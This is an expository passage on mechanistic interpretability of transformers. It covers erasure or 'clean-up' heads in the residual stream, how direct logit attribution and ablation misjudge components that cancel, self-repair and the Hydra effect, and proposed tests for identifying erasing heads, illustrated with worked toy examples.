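The case for clean-up assumes that an old output causes problems if it stays in the stream. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) provide a small test of this assumption in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer to sort lists of distinct whole numbers. Each model receives a list followed by a separator, then outputs the numbers from smallest to largest.

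Of 40 trained models, 17 needed both attention layers. In these models, the first attention layer seems to gather a rough upper limit for the next number, which helps the second find that number. By the end, the residual stream is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of two attention layers and two MLPs.

Gatmiry and colleagues removed the first attention layer's output right after the first MLP had read it. On average across models, the top prediction stayed the same at 99.9% of positions, and no model fell below 98.5%. The first MLP had evidently passed on whatever the rest of the model needed.

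They then left the first MLP's output in place for the second layer but subtracted it just before the final prediction. In 12 of the 17 models, the top prediction stayed the same at an average of 97.6% of positions. In the other five, it stayed the same at only 2% to 47% of positions, because their final predictions still depended on the first MLP's output.

The researchers did the clean-up themselves in this experiment, so it doesn't show that the models erase anything. It suggests that they often don't need to. In most of the models, these early outputs make little difference to the top prediction once later components have used them, and the models had already learned to sort lists of the training length almost perfectly. In the other five, the early outputs still matter, so an output that looks left over may still be in use.

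The result is weaker evidence about crowded streams. Only four components besides the embedding write to the stream in these models, so there is little competition for space. Gatmiry and colleagues also measured only the top prediction, and a leftover could lower the model's confidence in that prediction without changing it.

McDougall and colleagues report a related result in a real language model, GPT-2 Small. When they deleted the token's embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP had written its output, the average loss on the first 1,024 tokens of each of 3,000 documents fell from 3.047 to 3.044. The embedding was therefore slightly harmful after that point, perhaps because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, which makes the model more likely to repeat the current token. Training had not eliminated this small harm, so a model won't necessarily learn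 to clean up leftover information completely, even when it is harmful.

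## How attribution methods misjudge heads that share and cancel

Direct logit attribution (DLA) counts all of a head's output, even if later heads erase it. Ablation accounts for the erasure, but the result can look as if the model had repaired itself, and the clean-up heads' other work can distort that result further.

### Four misleading prompts

To build their four misleading prompts for GELU-4L, Janiak and colleagues looked for tokens whose unembedding directions consistently align with L0H2's output, then wrote prompts that those tokens would naturally continue. The model ranked the intended token first on all four prompts.

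| Prompt | Top prediction | Second prediction | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom" | "top" | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State" | "University" | 1.89 |
| The first line of a Python class, then "def" | "__" | "get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church" | "church" | 0.94 |

The logit differences belong to the whole model. On each prompt, DLA also gave L0H2 a sizeable score in favour of the top prediction.

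In the replacement test described earlier, which gave heads 300 unrelated texts, L0H2's score barely changed, while four other high-scoring heads lost most of theirs. If L0H2 favoured "bottom" because the prompt mentions a cupboard and its top, its score should have fallen too. Janiak and colleagues concluded that L0H2 doesn't directly contribute to the four predictions.

The replacement test can't establish this by itself, because a head that favours "bottom" in every text could still raise that token's logit in every text, as a constant bias would. The conclusion also depends on separate evidence that later heads erase most of what L0H2 writes. The researchers chose tokens that suit L0H2, so the prompts show that DLA can mislead but not how often it does.

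On ordinary text, the line of best fit between L0H2's effect and the clean-up part of the six heads' effect has a slope of −0.613, where −1 would mean perfect erasure. For every logit by which L0H2 seems to favour one token over the other, the clean-up heads cancel about 0.61 on average.

This is less than the 90.7% of L0H2's output that the heads remove, but the two figures needn't match. Suppose L0H2 writes (3, 1) and the clean-up heads write (−3, 0), which removes 90% of the vector. The heads cancel all of L0H2's effect on two tokens that the unembedding distinguishes by the first coordinate, but none of its effect on two tokens distinguished by the second.

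Janiak and colleagues recommend testing many prompts with different correct answers. L0H2 favours "bottom" over "top" about equally in every text, so its score counts towards the right answer when that is "bottom" and against it when it is "top". If the prompts are split equally between the two answers, its average score is close to zero. This works only for a writer whose output doesn't depend on the text. If a writer favours the right answer each time and later heads erase its output, its average score stays high however varied the prompts are.

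### Cancellation in other attribution methods

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists three sources of error in direct scores: the final normalisation, changes made by later MLPs, and cancellation by later heads. Cancellation can give a score the wrong sign. If a head adds 2.0 to a logit and this causes later heads to subtract 2.5, the head's true effect is −0.5.

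If attention weights are held fixed, later heads act linearly on an earlier output. The paper therefore suggests that researchers could in principle correct for their effect by learning a linear map from the early residual stream to the final one. This wouldn't work for MLPs, which aren't linear. The correction might work better in GELU-4L, where attention heads do most of the erasing in layer 2, than in large models, where most of the output that opposes neighbouring layers comes from MLPs.

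Direct scores also favour late components. In the model studied in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. But removing the 16 components with the most credit in the later half changed 32% of predictions, and doing the same in the earlier half changed 29%. Components that act only through later ones don't appear in the ranking. DLA could make both errors with L0H2, since it counts an effect that later heads mostly erase and misses whatever layer 1 does with the head's output before then.

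Attribution patching has a related problem, although it is meant to include indirect effects. It uses gradients to estimate the result of activation patching for every component, without running the model once for each. *AtP* (2024) reports that attribution patching can overlook important components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel.

In two of the three worst cases in one experiment, the component's direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times its total effect. The median ratio among components with any direct effect was 0.77. A ratio of 5.35 could mean that a component adds 5.35 to a logit directly and takes away 4.35 through later components, for a total effect of 1. If the gradients overestimate the 4.35 by 23%, the estimated total is zero. The component in the third case had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation can't explain it.

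The proposed remedy repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. Cancellation through the blocked layer then can't hide the component. The high ratios show that strong cancellation also occurs outside GELU-4L, but they don't show whether the cancelling components erase information, suppress a prediction or do something else.

### One writer, six clean-up heads

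A made-up example shows how much the result depends on the attribution method. Suppose a writer head adds 2.0 to the difference between two logits. Six clean-up heads each remove 0.2 of this, for a total of 1.2, or 60%, which is close to the proportion in GELU-4L. Each clean-up head also adds 0.5 to the difference through an unrelated function. No other component responds to any of these heads, and the normalisation stays fixed.

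| Method | Result | Includes the clean-up heads' other work? |
|---|---|---|
| DLA of the writer | +2.0 | No |
| DLA of one clean-up head | +0.3 | Yes |
| DLA of all six clean-up heads | +1.8 | Yes |
| Ablate the writer | −0.8 | No |
| Ablate one clean-up head | −0.3 | Yes |
| Ablate all six clean-up heads | −1.8 | Yes |
| Remove the writer's output from the six heads' value inputs | +1.2 | No |

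The DLA results are contributions to the logit difference, and the others are changes in it.

The three results for the writer's output are consistent with each other. DLA measures the 2.0 that the writer adds, patching only the V-composition path measures the 1.2 that the clean-up heads remove, and ablating the writer measures the 0.8 that is left. A researcher who uses only one of these methods could easily mistake its result for the head's importance.

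Both DLA and ablation make the clean-up heads look as if they support the first token. Each head does add 0.3 overall, so the arithmetic is correct, but the results don't indicate any clean-up. Ablating all six heads doesn't reveal it either, because the result combines the erasure with the heads' other effects.

The heads' unrelated work can also make clean-up look larger than it is. If each head's unrelated work instead subtracted 0.5 from the logit difference, ablating all six heads would raise the difference by 4.2. Attributing the whole change to clean-up would give 3.5 times its true effect of 1.2. Only the patch gives 1.2 in both cases, because it leaves the unrelated work in place.

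### Self-repair

Removing the writer in this example lowers the logit difference by 0.8, although the writer had added 2.0. Results like this are common in language models. Researchers call them self-repair, because later components seem to make up for the removed one.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that require factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared the layer's direct effect on the most likely token with how much that token's score changed when they replaced the layer's output with output from other prompts.

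For most prompts and layers, ablation showed a smaller effect than the direct score. It was expected to show at least as large an effect, since removing a layer should also harm later layers that use its output.

Two changes in later layers explained the difference. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 began to support the predicted token more strongly. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. Late MLPs that normally lower the predicted token's logit also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

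#### Erasure looks like repair

Only the first of these changes is repair in the ordinary sense. McGrath and colleagues show the difference with two toy models. In both, a writer normally adds 1 to an output and a later component responds to it.

| Later component | Writer intact | Writer ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Eraser | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Backup | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Ablating the writer doesn't change the output of either model, because the backup replaces the writer's contribution in one, and the eraser was already removing it before it reached the output in the other.

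Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair with a formula that includes both cases:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect

If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For the made-up writer above, it is −0.8 − (−2.0) = 1.2. All 1.2 comes from the six clean-up heads, which have nothing to erase once the writer is removed. Rushing and Nanda call this kind of self-repair anti-erasure.

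The slope of −0.613 in GELU-4L can also be read as self-repair, though Janiak and colleagues don't present it that way. When L0H2's output disappears, the change in the six heads' direct effect offsets about 61% of L0H2's lost effect. By Rushing and Nanda's formula, this is self-repair, even though no head takes over L0H2's function.

This self-repair happens only if a later component reads the writer's output. A component that recalculates the vector from the tokens, like the cancelling head in Anthropic's two-head algorithm, produces no self-repair. So Rushing and Nanda don't count it as erasure when an earlier component causes two later ones to write in opposite directions.

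#### How much of it comes from erasers?

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads rather than whole layers, using ordinary training text. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the right answer's logit rose after they removed a head that had supported it.

Part of the repair came from single neurons in the last MLP. When one head in Llama-7B was ablated, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. In Pythia-160M, most of the top compensating neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation, as erasers would.

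Different neurons contributed to the repair on different texts. No neuron in the Pythia experiment was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens, whereas the clean-up heads in GELU-4L oppose L0H2 on nearly every text. Many neurons also changed by small amounts that cancelled each other, so the strongest ones can seem to explain more than the whole repair.

Another part involves no component at all. Before unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head often makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by less and amplifies everything that remains. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after ablation, and no later component responds, then

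change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If the original logit is 15, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Self-repair is therefore 0.5 − 0.21 = 0.29, so a 2% change in the divisor hides more than half of the head's effect.

Rushing and Nanda put the contribution of normalisation at around 30%, but they describe this as a share of the self-repair in one place and as a share of the head's direct effect in another. Although they say the figure is a rough indication, it is large enough that self-repair alone does not establish the presence of an eraser.

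McDougall and colleagues studied another source of self-repair by ablating three name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small on sentences about two people. Two copy-suppression heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair, because they had less of a prediction to suppress once the name-copying heads were gone. Backup heads also responded, but by a different mechanism.

Adding all these sources together makes changes in self-repair hard to interpret. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned a model on the same kind of sentence and found that self-repair for one name-copying head grew steadily, until the behaviour changed abruptly. The paper suggests that training might have added backup heads, but stronger suppression of the copied name would also increase measured self-repair.

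It is also unclear why models have backups, since nobody removes their components in normal use. McGrath and colleagues found backups even in a model trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and had been suggested as the cause. They speculate that training may occasionally break components anyway, and note that others have suggested superposition as a cause. If superposition is the cause, some of the sharing between heads would have to extend to later layers, because other heads in the same layer can't respond to an ablation.

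#### An eraser that looks like a backup

Plotting each later head's direct effect before and after the ablation can separate erasers from backups. An eraser should move from a negative value towards zero, and a backup from zero to a positive value. The two can be indistinguishable if the heads also do other work.

| Later head | Writer intact | Writer ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Eraser with no other work | −0.2 | 0 |
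| Backup with no other work | 0 | +0.2 |
| Eraser whose other work adds 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Backup whose other work adds 0.3 | +0.3 | +0.5 |

Researchers might therefore have classed some clean-up heads as backup heads, especially if they looked only for heads that become more helpful after an ablation. Nobody seems to have checked whether any known backup heads are clean-up heads.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the most developed search for backups, could have the same difficulty. It first ablates a primary set of components, then ranks the remaining ones by how much the effect of ablating each has grown. On the task of completing sentences about two people, freezing the selected heads after the primary heads were gone sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name. Adding the selected heads to the known circuit lowered a measure of its incompleteness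 from 0.47 to 0.24.

These results show that the selected heads matter for self-repair, but not, by themselves, that the heads supply anything new. In the last two rows of the table, ablating the later head lowers the logit by 0.3 while the writer is present and by 0.5 once the writer is removed, so an eraser and a backup would get the same rank. Freezing doesn't distinguish them either. A frozen eraser keeps subtracting 0.2 with nothing to erase, and a frozen backup doesn't add 0.2, so both leave the logit 0.2 lower than it would be without freezing.

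### The choice of replacement

Results also depend on what a researcher substitutes for a head's output. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output, and resample ablation uses the head's output on another text. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) places all three on one scale, where 1 is the component's normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the reverse signal. The positions of zero and mean ablation on this scale vary from prompt to prompt, and the position of resample ablation should depend on the other text.

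In the example with the made-up writer, suppose the clean-up heads always remove 60% of what it writes. Replacing the writer's output with zero lowers the logit difference by 0.8, and replacing it with its exact opposite lowers the difference by 1.6. The writer seems twice as important in the second experiment, even though the clean-up heads remove the same fraction of its output in both.

L0H2's output seems to depend very little on the words in a text, so its average output and its output at the same position in another text should both be close to the original. Mean and resample ablation, which substitute these outputs for the original, might therefore change almost nothing, even if layer 1 relies on L0H2's output. To find out what the head does, a researcher has to remove its output rather than replace it.

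That conflicts with some of Rushing and Nanda's advice. They recommend avoiding zero ablation because it changes the length of the stream the most. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, zero ablation reduced the divisor on every token they examined, compared with about 91% of tokens for resample ablation. They suggest instead freezing the normalisation or patching only selected paths, and both allow a researcher to zero a nearly constant output with less disturbance. Janiak and colleagues patched selected paths when they removed L0H2's output from the clean-up heads' value inputs.

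*Every Ablation Is a Dose* adds that the usual way of measuring self-repair works less well further from the unembedding, and argues that this is why every compensating component found so far is in a late layer. Clean-up heads in the early or middle layers of a large model may have gone undetected for the same reason.

### Testing whether a head cleans up

No single method can establish that a head cleans up information, but several together can rule out most other explanations. Researchers have done the first three steps below for GELU-4L, but they have done only part of the fourth, and that was for a different purpose.

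| Step | What clean-up predicts | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Use varied prompts | The later heads oppose the writer on most texts, whatever the right answer is | Janiak and colleagues, in GELU-4L |
| Project the stream on the writer's output at each layer | The ratio rises to about 1, stays there for a while and then falls | Janiak and colleagues, in GELU-4L |
| Patch the path from the writer to the later heads' values | The opposition mostly stops | Janiak and colleagues, in GELU-4L |
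| Ablate the writer and the later heads together | The writer matters more once the later heads are gone | Gong and colleagues, but to find backups |
| Search sparse attention units | Some units read the writer's output and write its negative | Apparently nobody |

#### Path patching with controls

A researcher can make the patch more informative by scaling the writer's output on the path to the later heads instead of only removing it. Halving the output should halve the erasure. The scaled output should stay near its normal range, because models respond unpredictably to activations that no text would produce. Patrawala and colleagues found that a layer's correction of the previous layer's output began to weaken once they amplified that output beyond twice its normal strength.

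The later heads should also respond much less to a random vector of the same length, but nobody seems to have published this comparison for GELU-4L.

#### Ablating writer and erasers together

Ablating the six heads measures the combined effect of the erasure and whatever else the heads do, but comparing four runs can separate the two. The numbers continue the made-up example and give the change in logit difference from the normal run.

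| | Writer intact | Writer ablated | Cost of losing the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up heads intact | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Clean-up heads ablated | −1.8 | −3.8 | 2.0 |

The writer's effect is 1.2 larger without the clean-up heads, so they erase exactly 1.2 of it. Their other work doesn't affect this difference because they do it in both runs of the first row and in neither run of the second.

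This comparison works only if the heads' other work doesn't depend on the writer. If a clean-up head also uses the writer's output to calculate something new, the comparison includes that effect too. Removing backup heads also makes the writer matter more, so the comparison alone can't show erasure. The patch must also show that the heads write against the writer's own vector.

The same four runs are possible with a single clean-up head. In the example, each head makes a difference of 0.2, and the six differences add up to the joint result. If the differences didn't add up in a real model, later components might be responding to the total left in the stream, or the heads might depend on each other in some other way. Checking the eight heads in one layer of GELU-4L exhaustively would involve 256 combinations. With 32 heads there are more than four billion, so a researcher would need a way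 to choose among them, such as Gong and colleagues' ranking.

#### Searching for erasing units

The last step would look for clean-up without starting from a known head. In the sparse replacement layers that He and colleagues trained, each unit reads along one direction r and writes along one direction w. If such a unit attends fully to a position where a writer has written b, its contribution has a projection ratio on b of

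(r · b)(w · b) / ‖b‖²

A value near −1 means that the unit erases the writer's output. The simpler test of looking for units whose two directions point opposite ways would miss some of these units. If b is (2, 1), r is (0, 1) and w is (−2, −1), the ratio is exactly −1, although the cosine similarity between r and w is only −0.45. The unit detects the writer's output by one coordinate but removes both coordinates.

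The search would also find units that are not erasers. One unit that He and colleagues found in Pythia-160M attends to an earlier mention of a subject and lowers the chance of repeating it. If what it lowers resembles what it reads, it could be mistaken for an eraser. Comparing units with the outputs of actual earlier heads, rather than only with themselves, would remove some of these false positives, and path patching could test the rest.

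Another possible starting point is the multitoken transcoders that Jermyn and colleagues trained. Some of their features attended only to the current token, even when the transcoders had to predict only the attention layer's output. Heads therefore do some work that doesn't move information between positions, which could include erasing what an earlier head wrote at the same position. The head loadings of such a feature would also show which heads share it.

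Failing to find clean-up in a replacement layer would be weak evidence that it doesn't happen. In one comparison, He and colleagues' replacement layer left more than 11% of the variance in the original output unexplained. By the rough estimate given earlier, clean-up makes up only about 5% of the variance in the GELU-4L heads' direct effects. These figures come from different models and measure different things, but they suggest that the unexplained variance could include an entire clean-up mechanism. If the removed vector is nearly the same everywhere, as L0H2's seems to be, a dictionary with a constant output term could also reproduce its removal without using any unit.
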